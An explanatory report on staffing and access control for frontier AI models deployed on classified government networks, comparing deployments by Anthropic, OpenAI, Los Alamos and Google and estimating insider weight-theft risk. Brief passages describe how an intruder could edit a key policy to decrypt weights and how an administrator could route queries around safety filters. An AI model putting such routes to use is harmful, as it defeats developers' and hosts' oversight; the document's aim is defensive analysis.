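# Who runs a frontier AI model inside a government facility: the developer's cleared engineers or the host's staff

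## What jobs does running a frontier model inside a customer's facility involve?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day, usually a language model that takes in text and produces text, code or commands for other software. Its developer is the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Most customers use the model over the internet, on machines that the developer owns or rents. A government that wants to put secret material into the model generally cannot do this, so it brings the model into its own data centre, laboratory or classified cloud and becomes the model's host.

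Somebody then has to look after the machines and the model inside the facility. This can be the developer's employees, the government's staff, or an integrator, which is a contractor or cloud company, such as Palantir or Amazon Web Services, that installs or runs the model for the host. The choice affects what each group could steal or misuse, who answers for failures, and how much control the government has over a system it depends on. Most public documents on the subject are American, and so are the rules described here.

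### Why somebody inside can always reach the weights

A trained model is mostly its weights, a very large file of learned numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. Anyone who copies the file can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's filters.

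To answer a query, the machine converts the user's text into numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by the weights. Encryption protects the weights file on disk, but the machine needs the real values of both the text and the weights for this calculation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge methods for computing on encrypted numbers too immature for models of this size and treat full decryption as a requirement. So whenever the model is answering, the machine's memory holds readable copies of the weights and the government's text.

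According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models during serving, the readable weights also stay in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and anyone with access to the same hardware can potentially extract them.

Confidential computing reduces the exposure by using hardware to seal off a region of memory, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the operating system cannot read. The hardware also issues a signed proof of which program is running inside. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, stresses that for AI the protection must extend beyond the main processor to the weights in accelerator memory and the prompts on their way in and out.

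### Classified networks and the people allowed on them

A classified network carries information the government has formally marked as secret. The United States uses three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some material has additional controls, such as those for Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI).

Many such networks sit behind an air gap. Under the standard definition, discussed in Josefowitz's industry mailing-list post *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (2022), two systems have no physical connection and data crosses between them only by hand. People who work with both systems call the protected one the high side and the other the low side, according to TechTarget's *air gapping*, and administrators must carry every update across themselves. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that never needs a link to Google or the internet. Behind an air gap, the developer cannot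 patch the model, monitor its use or switch it off from headquarters. Someone inside the facility has to do each of these tasks, so it matters a great deal whether that person works for the developer or the host.

That person needs a personnel clearance, which is the government's finding that an individual is eligible for access to classified information. They must also have a need to know the particular information, according to the *FAQs* of DCSA, the US defence agency that handles clearances for industry. An employer cannot grant or revoke a clearance. Foreign citizens are ineligible apart from rare limited authorisations, so a developer that recruits internationally has fewer employees to choose from.

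The company also needs a clearance, called a facility clearance. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* defines this as a determination that an organisation, such as a company or university, rather than a building, is eligible for access to classified information. The federal rule, eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, bars a company from applying for itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Employees get no access until the company is cleared, so hiring engineers who already hold clearances is not enough. The company needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

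Both clearances concern the government's secrets. Neither tells the developer whether a cleared government administrator will take good care of its weights.

Finally, someone has to authorize the system to operate. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *authorizing official* as a senior federal official with the authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Another NIST definition describes the authorization itself as a decision "to explicitly accept the risk". The authorizing official can refuse to let the system run, and does not need to work on the machines.

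### The jobs and the powers that come with them

The table gives the powers each job carries in an ordinary installation, one without confidential computing. A single person may hold several jobs.

| Job | Can see | Can copy | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the hardware | The equipment; memory contents only through a physical attack | Disks, normally encrypted; weights only through a physical attack | Chips, memory modules, cabling | Everything, by cutting the power |
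| Administering the operating system and virtual machines | Nearly everything in memory, prompts and answers included | The loaded weights; whole virtual machines | System settings, security policy, installed programs | Everything |
| Holding the encryption keys | Records of who used the keys | The weights, given the encrypted file as well | Who may decrypt | The next loading of the model, but not a copy already in memory |
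| Running the serving software | Prompts, answers, loaded weights | The weights | The model's settings and standing instructions; the code that handles each query | The model |
| Running the safety stack | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers, but not the weights | What the filters block or report | Single queries or users; all traffic, if it passes through one gateway |
| Reading logs | Recorded prompts, answers and administrators' actions | The records | Nothing, with read-only rights | Nothing directly |
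| Installing new versions | The incoming files | The weights, if they arrive unencrypted or with their key | The model, the serving software and the filters | The model, through a faulty update; improvements, by withholding them |
| Using the model | The user's own prompts and answers | Answers, which can serve to train an imitation | Only the user's own prompts | Nothing by right, though heavy queries can slow the service |

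Guards and technicians have little access by design, but confidential computing protects less against them than against anyone else. *C8s* (2026), a design for running sealed workloads across a cluster of machines, assumes that whoever racks and cables the hardware will not probe the memory bus, swap memory modules or use the debugging ports. Recent attacks on sealed environments, which *C8s* cites, used this kind of physical access. The same design treats one company as trustworthy when it owns the hardware but untrustworthy when it operates the virtual machines. The table should be read the same way, with powers belonging to each job rather than to the employer, because an employer can hold one job without the next.

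Administrators of the machines are at the other extreme. They work through what engineers call the control plane, a set of interfaces from which, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it, an operator can shut services down, duplicate them or reconfigure them, security policy included. There is also a route underneath the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, describe the small management controller on each server's motherboard, which lets an administrator restart the machine, install firmware and control how it boots, whatever the main system is doing. (NIST guidance of this kind does not automatically apply to national security systems. The machinery is much the same.)

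*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a paper on distributed AI services, notes that running a model locally keeps the data in the right place and under the institution's policies, but still exposes the readable text to the administrators of the local machines. A government therefore doesn't get secrecy simply by running the model in its own building.

The encryption keys usually sit in a key management system, software that never reveals a key and decrypts only for requesters that its policy approves. Whoever can edit that policy therefore controls who can decrypt the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the policy to grant themselves decryption rights and decrypts the file. An employee with a legitimate job but the wrong permissions could do the same.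 For the most dangerous models, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, recommend generating and keeping the key inside the sealed environment, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of their report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which would leave a key holder with almost nothing to do.

The serving software loads the weights, passes each prompt through the model and returns the answer. In a sealed installation, the software's operator may be unable to see the weights, prompts or answers, but whoever builds the software can still add a hidden function that leaks weights or prompts. The other parties will not find that function by reading the published source code if the finished program differs from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties each build the program separately and compare the results.

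The safety stack around the model consists of the classifiers, filters and monitoring that detect or block forbidden uses. Much of it can run in what Guo and Tomlinson call an AI gateway, a single entry point that routes requests, limits their rate and filters their content. The stack's operators need to see the text of the prompts, as do the people who read the logs, since security and audit rules often require a record of both prompts and answers. In a classified facility, log readers must therefore have clearance and a need to know for whatever users type, and a developer that wants to check for misuse has to ask for access to its customer's classified information.

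Installing a new version is an occasional job, but it gives the installer unusually wide powers because one delivery can replace the model, its software and its filters. Guo and Tomlinson want a human to give final approval before any model goes live, as much to prevent the accidental release of a wrong or unapproved model as to prevent sabotage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes much further and proposes facilities with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, which would leave the installer very little to do. RAND concedes that these constraints limit where such a facility is useful.

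Ordinary users cannot copy the file, but they can send the model many questions and train a smaller model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Guo and Tomlinson count this as theft when an attacker does it, and advise operators to log queries and answers to catch it.

### Four ways to hand out the jobs

An arrangement's name depends on who administers model serving. In the table, this chiefly means the serving software, and usually also the machines it runs on, the keys and new versions.

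In a developer-operated installation, the developer's cleared employees hold those jobs, while the host's staff use the model and normally guard the building. In a host-operated installation, government staff administer the serving, and the developer supplies the weights and may also give advice. In an integrator-operated installation, employees of a contractor or cloud company do the jobs for the host, and the developer and the government may both lack administrator rights. In any of these arrangements, either side can be responsible for the safety stack and the logs, so a description of a deployment is incomplete unless it covers who handles them.

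Split operation divides the jobs so that sensitive actions, such as decrypting the weights or putting a new version live, need both the developer's staff and the host's. Giving different jobs to different organisations is not enough to achieve this. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes an arrangement for medical data at CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, in which the centre provides the machines while each institution runs its own model-serving software and alone holds the keys to its stored data. This keeps the centre out of the stored records, but each institution can still decrypt its own records without anyone else's approval. That is intended at CSCS, but it would defeat the purpose of split operation. The powers in the table also overlap. If the developer holds the keys and the host administers ordinary, unsealed machines, the host's administrators can copy the weights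 as soon as the developer has unlocked them.

Commercial products already let a host divide these jobs finely. Google divides the work in its air-gapped cloud among infrastructure operators, who install hardware, apply upgrades and monitor security logs; platform administrators, who control access and networks; and application operators, whose work includes deploying models. It warns that every organisation divides the work differently. Within those groups, Google's *Predefined role descriptions* lists separate rights for viewing audit-log backups and for managing the ready-made AI services. On a related appliance, Google offers a security administrator role that can rewrite permissions but cannot access the customer's projects. A host should examine such a role carefully, given what an edit to a key policy can do.

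### From adviser to administrator

These arrangements differ in degree, and the phrase "the developer's engineers are on site" fits nearly all of them. An Anthropic job advertisement for the government sector lists demonstrations, technical workshops and regular travel to customers, with an active clearance "strongly preferred". Someone could do all of that without an account on the host's machines. Another Anthropic advertisement is for a role coordinating with cleared cloud providers and integrators to get models deployed, which leaves the hands-on work to those companies.

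OpenAI advertises for people who work more directly on the systems. A forward-deployed engineer is employed by a developer or vendor and works with the customer, often on the customer's premises. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* describes engineers who embed with government customers and lead "complex deployments of frontier models in production". Teal's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, a copy of the posting on a jobs site, lists an active Top Secret/SCI clearance, production-grade programming and familiarity with Kubernetes, the software that starts and manages programs across many servers. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* describes on-site work to secure the infrastructure itself.

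An engineer with those skills could hold nearly every power in the table, or could work only on helping analysts write better prompts. Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, but what that person can do depends on which accounts, keys and rooms the host and the developer give them access to. Two engineers with the same title and clearance may have completely different powers.

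## Who does those jobs in the deployments known so far?

Companies and officials have said very little publicly about who runs frontier models on classified networks, though they have said a good deal about what the models do there. Four deployments are documented well enough to compare: Anthropic's Claude on systems owned by Palantir and Amazon, OpenAI's models under a February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, an OpenAI model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Google's Gemini on machines with no outside connection. Google's contract terms identify the operator. For the other three, the evidence is indirect, such as who owns the platform, who carried the weights in, or what a developer lists as its own contribution.

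### Claude on Palantir's and Amazon's systems

For a time the Pentagon relied on Claude alone. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called it a mistake that the department was "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Claude reached the classified networks through other companies' systems. When Anthropic announced a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, it said its earliest federal deployments had begun more than a year before. It named Palantir, whose software combines an agency's data for its analysts, as a partner that had Claude in its "mission workflows on classified networks". Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, ran on Amazon Web Services infrastructure.

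Anthropic did not say who administers the model serving, so calling the arrangement integrator-operated is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Palantir and Amazon own the systems, and a vendor has little reason to give a supplier the administrator accounts for its platform. Anthropic also recruits someone to coordinate with cleared cloud providers and integrators, and it would be less likely to create that role if its own engineers ran the servers. Most of what Anthropic said it would do under the Pentagon agreement is advisory: finding good uses for the models, helping defence experts anticipate misuse by adversaries, and exchanging technical insights and performance data.

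Anthropic was also to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", which fits an adviser's role less well than the other items on its list. Fine-tuning here means continuing a model's training on the department's own material, which changes its weights. Whoever runs that training has the weights and the data on the same machine, so Anthropic's staff would have far more access than an adviser if they did it themselves. Anthropic did not specify who would do the training or whether the data would be classified.

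It is also unclear how Palantir and Amazon divide the work. Amazon presumably guards the physical machines Claude Gov runs on and runs the virtual machines, and Palantir presumably runs the application its users type into. Either company could handle the serving software and the encryption keys, which lie between those two layers.

Anthropic controls one safeguard without having anyone on site, because it trains the model's refusal behaviour into the weights before delivery. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" than the company's ordinary ones. Anthropic sets this behaviour even if an integrator holds every administrator account. To change it later, Anthropic would have to get somebody to install a new version.

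### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, as Anthropic's talks with the department were collapsing. It published an account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day and added to it on 2 March. The account, whose title uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, gives more detail on architecture and staffing than Anthropic's announcements did.

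OpenAI describes a "cloud-only deployment, with a safety stack that we run". It will not supply models without safety training or with the guardrails off, and it will not install models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a vehicle. In a cloud, every query goes to central machines, where filters can screen it before it reaches the model. OpenAI expects this design to let it "independently verify", including by running and updating classifiers, that the department respects three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

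OpenAI promises that its own cleared forward-deployed engineers will be "helping the government" and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". (Alignment researchers work on making models behave as their developers intend.) OpenAI does not say that any of these people will hold administrator rights, keep the encryption keys or run the serving software. Neither phrase specifies what they will have the power to do. "In the loop" could mean approving every change or taking an occasional phone call, and OpenAI adds only that the researchers will "help improve systems over time".

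The promise to run the safety stack is more informative, because that job requires access to the classified cloud. If the cloud is air-gapped, either cleared OpenAI employees have accounts inside it, or someone else's staff install the classifiers that OpenAI sends them. OpenAI's claim of "full discretion" over the stack is compatible with both. Its claim to verify uses independently fits the first better, since a company that only ships filters learns nothing from them unless someone reports back. But even if OpenAI employees have accounts for running the filters, they may not have access to the model's servers.

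OpenAI does not name the cloud provider, whose employees would most likely administer the machines. The department planned a working group of cloud providers, the AI developers and its own policy and operational staff, so the providers evidently have some role.

It is also unclear how binding the staffing promises are. OpenAI quotes the contract on permitted and forbidden uses but describes the architecture and personnel in its own words, so an outsider cannot tell whether the contract entitles OpenAI to station engineers with the department, how many, or with which accounts. Even if it does, those engineers might not be able to enforce OpenAI's limits. The trade press offers no independent check, since *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) relies on OpenAI's account of the safeguards.

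OpenAI says the March addition includes the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. The staffing promises made in February therefore do not cover those agencies.

### An OpenAI model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, runs OpenAI's o3 model on its own supercomputer, Venado. Accounts differ on who installed the model. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), OpenAI wrote that it would work with Microsoft and "deploy o1 or another o-series model on Venado". Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Joshua Keating's report of a visit in January 2026, describes a partnership that allowed the laboratory to install the model.

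Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer. The announcement quoted OpenAI's chief product officer but did not say who installed or administered the model.

The delivery of the weights is better documented. Vox reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security in May 2025, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. So OpenAI kept custody of the weights until they reached the laboratory. Vox does not report who then loaded them, or whether the representative stayed.

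Venado was not yet on a classified network in May. Los Alamos National Laboratory had already announced that the machine would move to one, where its researchers would share it with those at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. According to Vox, the move came in August and cut off some scientific projects that had been using the machine. So even if OpenAI's people did the installation in May, they may not have accounts on the classified network now.

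The laboratory's own staff are the most likely administrators. Venado went into service in 2024, before o3 arrived, and stands in the laboratory's computing complex with five other supercomputers. The laboratory has its own director for high-performance computing and has run such machines for decades. It does not need to hand over a machine to add a model to it.

OpenAI described a narrow role for its cleared researchers. For work on nuclear security, they were to provide "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety. Reviewers have to know what the scientists want to do, which may itself be secret, but they do not need an account on Venado.

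It makes more sense to call Venado host-operated than integrator-operated, even though the host's staff at Los Alamos work for a contractor. The contractor, Triad National Security, manages the whole laboratory, including weapons research, for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Triad was not brought in to run a model, and its employees are in much the same position as government staff elsewhere on questions of theft, secrecy and control.

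Microsoft's role is less clear. Venado is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips, and Microsoft does not appear in the laboratory's August announcement. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for AI computing infrastructure and said it looked forward to more government projects with it. Microsoft could therefore plausibly host OpenAI's models in a classified cloud, including under the Pentagon agreement, but this does not establish whether Microsoft's employees, OpenAI's or the government's would administer model serving there.

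### Gemini on Google's air-gapped machines

Google both trains Gemini and sells the air-gapped cloud it runs on. Gemini became generally available on that cloud in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash as covered by the Pentagon's provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, its cloud category for Secret data. Google had earlier announced authorizations of the platform itself for Secret and Top Secret work. These documents show that agencies may use the system, but not how many run Gemini on it.

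Customers can choose who operates the platform as a whole. According to a 2025 product page, Google can run it alone, leave it to a trusted partner or share the work with one, and the customer can specify the operators' citizenship and clearances. The partners include T-Systems and World Wide Technology. Google's contract terms also provide for a "Customer-Operated Solution".

Hosts have less choice about who operates the installation if they want generative models. Under its standard terms, Google makes the foundation models in one interface, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API, "only available as part of a Google-Operated Solution", which is the plainest commitment to developer operation in any of the four cases. The customer may send queries through the interface but gets no licence to the models and may not download any part of them. A host that insists on running the installation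 itself would apparently have to do without those models.

The clause still leaves room for doubt. Google's terms, last modified in April 2026, do not define "Google-Operated Solution", so a system run by a partner's cleared staff on Google's behalf might qualify. Google's compliance list puts Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash under a separate heading from the Agent Platform, so the clause may not cover every installation of Gemini. An American agency can also negotiate different terms.

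Google's operators may not be the only people with access to the models, either. Google requires each customer to limit access to its software and models to a reasonable number of people who need it to deploy or maintain the services. The customer must let only those people copy, back up or modify the models, must secure the rooms and escort visitors, and must tell Google promptly of any breach. Google would have little reason to require this if a customer's staff could never reach the files. But the rules cover every model that Google has trained and not released openly, so they may be meant for simpler models that some customers run themselves.

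Even when the host operates the installation, Google's staff may occasionally need to enter the building. Under the support terms, the customer must arrange access for Google and anyone Google designates if a repair or other support requires it, but the customer decides who may see its data.

Routine updates do not require a visit. According to Google, whoever carries the software across the air gap verifies the copy with a checksum, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes. If Google is not the operator, the customer must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice.

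Google gives customers more say over safety filters than OpenAI describes giving the Pentagon. If the service permits it, a Google customer can disable or modify the filters, or instruct Google to do so, and then takes sole responsibility for the output. Google may therefore run the servers while the customer decides how strict the filters are. OpenAI says it runs the filters itself but does not say who runs the servers.

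Google has a third option, for customers whose machines are not air-gapped. In this connected version, Google puts Gemini inside confidential virtual machines on certified hardware that the customer orders and installs. The customer owns and guards the equipment, but the design should keep the customer's administrators from reading the memory in which the model runs.

### After Claude: the position in autumn 2026

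By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Anthropic's models, Michael told reporters, and he expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting platform, had moved months earlier. Vincent reports that Maven's users had by then tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, as well as Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

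The developers changed but Palantir's platform stayed, which suggests that Palantir's staff kept doing the same jobs, whatever new people OpenAI and xAI brought with them. Michael's comments were about the models' speed and quality, not how OpenAI's staffing promises work on Maven. OpenAI may run its own safety stack between Palantir's users and the model, with its engineers working alongside Palantir's. Or Palantir may administer everything, and OpenAI may supply only filters and advice.

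GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, has its own custom version of ChatGPT. According to Smith, the department counted more than a million users in the first two months, but that count does not show how many people use a model on a classified network. The staffing may differ too, since suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the Pentagon's classified and unclassified systems, according to Vincent. An announcement that a model is "available to the military" may refer only to GenAI.mil, in which case it is not evidence that the developer has cleared staff.

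### The table of jobs, filled in

"Not stated" means that the announcements and terms described above leave the job unassigned. "Probably" marks an inference.

| Job | Claude through Palantir and Amazon | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | o3 at Los Alamos | Gemini on air-gapped machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the hardware | Probably Amazon | Not stated | Probably the laboratory | The customer |
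| Administering the operating system and virtual machines | Probably Amazon or Palantir | Not stated | Probably the laboratory | Google, at least for Agent Platform models |
| Holding the encryption keys | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Running the serving software | Probably Amazon or Palantir | Not stated | Probably the laboratory | Google, at least for Agent Platform models |
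| Running the safety stack | Not stated | OpenAI | Not stated; OpenAI's cleared researchers review some uses | Not stated; the customer may change filters where the service permits |
| Reading logs | Not stated | Not stated, though OpenAI expects to verify uses | Not stated | Infrastructure operators and platform administrators, whose employers vary |
| Installing new versions | Not stated | OpenAI updates the classifiers; not stated for the model | OpenAI delivered the weights; accounts differ on the installer | Probably Google where it is the operator; otherwise the customer |
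| Using the model | Defence and intelligence agencies | The Pentagon, except its intelligence agencies | Researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories | The customer's staff |

The row for encryption keys is the most serious gap, given how much an edit to the key policy can do.

Of the four arrangements, the most used is the one in which a contractor or cloud company serves the model. The Pentagon relied on Claude this way, and it kept Palantir's platform when it changed developers. The inference about who holds which account could be wrong in some details, but nothing in Anthropic's description of its own role indicates that its employees ran the servers.

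The evidence so far that developers' cleared engineers work inside government facilities consists mostly of announcements. OpenAI has promised such engineers to the Pentagon and advertises for them, but it has not published what they may access. Google goes further on paper, but as a cloud company it already employs people to operate machines for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to build up that workforce or borrow one. At Los Alamos, the host's staff probably do run the model, but this is a single case, and the lab has far more experience running supercomputers than most agencies have.

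None of the four deployments is clearly a split operation. The Pentagon agreement would come closest if OpenAI runs the filters while another company runs the servers. But an administrator who can route queries around the filters can use the model without OpenAI's consent. A split operation would need a technical mechanism to prevent this, and OpenAI has not described one.

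## Who could copy the weights under each arrangement?

An installation's access set is everyone who, acting alone, could copy the weights or change the running system. Only the ability to copy matters for theft, and in an ordinary installation the people who have it are mainly the machines' administrators, the operators of the serving software and whoever installs new versions.

Identifying everyone who could copy the weights requires checking accounts, keys and permissions person by person, and counting anyone with two jobs only once. It is easy to leave people out. The set includes administrators who cannot read the weights but can grant themselves permission, anyone who can edit the key policy, whoever looks after backups if those contain readable weights, and whoever holds the emergency account for when nobody else can log in.

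When the host runs the system, the government's administrators could copy the weights, and so could any of the developer's staff who kept an account after helping to install the model. At Los Alamos, the people with this ability would probably include everyone who administers the Venado supercomputer, even those who never work with o3.

When an integrator operates the installation, it can be set up so that neither the host's nor the developer's staff can copy the weights, but staff at two other companies may be able to. With Claude, those who could copy the weights might include administrators at Amazon, Palantir or both, depending on who runs the serving software.

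In a developer-operated installation, the developer's engineers could copy the weights, and so could every host employee who still has administrator rights on the underlying machines. Governments have ordinary reasons to keep those rights. Their staff may patch the operating system on every server in the building or search the machines for intruders. An authorizing official may also not want to accept the risk of a system that no government employee can inspect.

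So sending the developer's engineers replaces the host's administrators only if somebody also takes away the administrators' rights. If nobody does, it adds people. (A split operation that worked would have an empty access set, since a thief would need an accomplice.)

### An example facility

The numbers in this example are assumptions, because no deployment has published real ones. Suppose twelve government administrators can copy the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that one particular administrator does not steal is 99.9%, and the chance that none of the twelve does is 0.999 multiplied by itself twelve times. The risk of at least one theft in the year is what remains. With n people and a yearly chance p for each, it is

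1 − (1 − p)^n

which comes to about 1.2% for the twelve administrators. When p is this small, the answer is very close to n times p.

Now suppose the developer sends six cleared engineers to run the model, and the host removes machine-level access from seven of its twelve administrators, keeping five for patching and security monitoring. Eleven people can then copy the weights, and the yearly risk is about 1.1%, down from 1.2% before the engineers came. That is a small reduction for the work of hiring, clearing and housing six engineers. If the host removes access from all twelve administrators, the risk falls to 0.6%. If it removes access from none, eighteen people can copy the weights and the risk rises to 1.8%.

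The same calculation works for an integrator. If eight people at a cloud company administer the virtual machines, six at another contractor run the serving software, and nobody else could copy the weights, the yearly risk is about 1.4%.

Over five years, the cumulative risk is about 5.8% for the original twelve administrators, 5.4% for the mixed team of eleven and 8.6% for the full eighteen. This assumes that people lose their accounts on the day they leave the job. Each account left open after its owner leaves adds another person who could copy the weights.

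### Where the ranking flips

The example assumes, only for convenience, that engineers and administrators are equally likely to steal the weights. The table shows the yearly risk if the engineers are half or twice as likely to do so as the host's administrators.

| Who can copy the weights | Everyone at 0.1% | Engineers at 0.05%, administrators at 0.1% | Engineers at 0.2%, administrators at 0.1% |
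|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve host administrators | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Six engineers, no host administrators | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Six engineers, five host administrators | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Six engineers, twelve host administrators | 1.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

In general, bringing in engineers lowers the risk when the number of engineers times their yearly chance of stealing is smaller than the number of removed administrators times theirs. With six engineers and seven removed administrators, the break-even ratio is seven to six, so the host-operated installation is safer if each engineer is 17% more likely to steal than an administrator. If the host removes all twelve administrators, it is safer only if each engineer is more than twice as likely to steal. If the host removes nobody, it is always safer, because even very honest engineers add a little risk.

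The size of p hardly affects the order of the risks. A yearly chance of 0.1% may well be much too high, because several million Americans hold clearances and prosecutors bring only a handful of cases a year for stealing secrets. Dividing every chance in the table by a hundred would divide every risk by about a hundred without changing their order.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. Colleagues share managers, grievances and a vetting process, and a recruiter who has won over one of them may get an introduction to the next. If their decisions are correlated in this way, the formula overstates the chance that at least one person in a group steals the weights. In the extreme case, where either all twelve administrators steal or none does, twelve people are no riskier than one. Engineers from a second employer have different grievances and went through a different hiring process,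 so adding six of them probably adds more risk than adding six more administrators from the same office, which counts somewhat against mixed teams.

The developer also has reason to count potential thieves differently from the host. It keeps the same weights on its own servers, so an engineer who can already copy them there adds no new potential thief by moving to a government facility, while every host administrator does. That favours sending the developer's own staff, but only those who already had access to the weights. An engineer hired for government work because they already held a clearance may never have had that access.

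### Insiders on record, by employer

The most important question, then, is whether a developer's engineer is more likely to steal the weights than a government administrator, and by how much. The closest thing to evidence is the record of prosecutions.

Several recent cases involve government staff. Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that looks for insider threats. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it secrets. The FBI began investigating in March 2025 and arrested him that May, after he left material at an agreed spot. At his arrest, he was charged with attempting to transmit national defence information, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*.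 He pleaded guilty in August 2026.

Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst with a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI, passed on documents that then appeared on social media in October 2024. He received 37 months in prison, according to MCAC's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison* (2025).

In the most famous contractor case, Edward Snowden gave journalists a large store of National Security Agency documents in 2013. He worked at the agency for Booz Allen Hamilton and had earlier administered systems there for Dell. Federal prosecutors charged him that June with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. Snowden went to Russia, and no American court has tried him. His case is the closest match to the jobs in an AI installation, because systems administrators can ordinarily access far more than they need to read.

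Peter Williams stole files that were more like weights, because they were valuable and worked for whoever held a copy. He managed a unit of a defence contractor that developed software exploits, which are tools for breaking into computers, for the US government and selected allies. According to the Justice Department, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to take at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

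Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from the California company where he worked as an engineer. The trade secrets involved technology the company had developed for the government to detect missile launches. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department.

In one of two prominent cases at AI developers, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from the company's network in 2022 and 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered the chips, networking and software that Google's data centres use to train and serve large models. At the time, Ding was in talks to join one Chinese technology company and was founding another.

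In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended the theft to benefit China's government or knew that it would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

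The other case is unproven. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Alfozan, who had no authority to enter an executive conference room or join meetings there, hid a recorder behind its television. He is charged only with intercepting conversations, which carries a sentence of up to five years.

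Alfozan pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data. It also saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*).

The two developer cases are poor evidence about the engineers a developer would send into a classified facility, because Ding is a Chinese national and Alfozan is a Saudi national, and neither could ordinarily have obtained an American clearance. Laatsch, Rahman and Snowden all had clearances, and their cases show that a clearance fails to stop some thieves, whoever employs them. The cases give no reason to think a cleared engineer at OpenAI or Google is more or less dangerous than a cleared administrator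 at the Pentagon.

### Why the cases give no rates

These cases can't be used to calculate a theft rate for each employer, because nobody has published how many people at each one could have taken what these people took. The count of thefts is also incomplete, since it leaves out thieves whom nobody caught, employees whom a company dismissed quietly, and cases that a government kept secret to protect its sources. Legal labels are unreliable too, because a list of economic-espionage convictions would have included Ding in July 2026 but not in September, though what he did had not changed.

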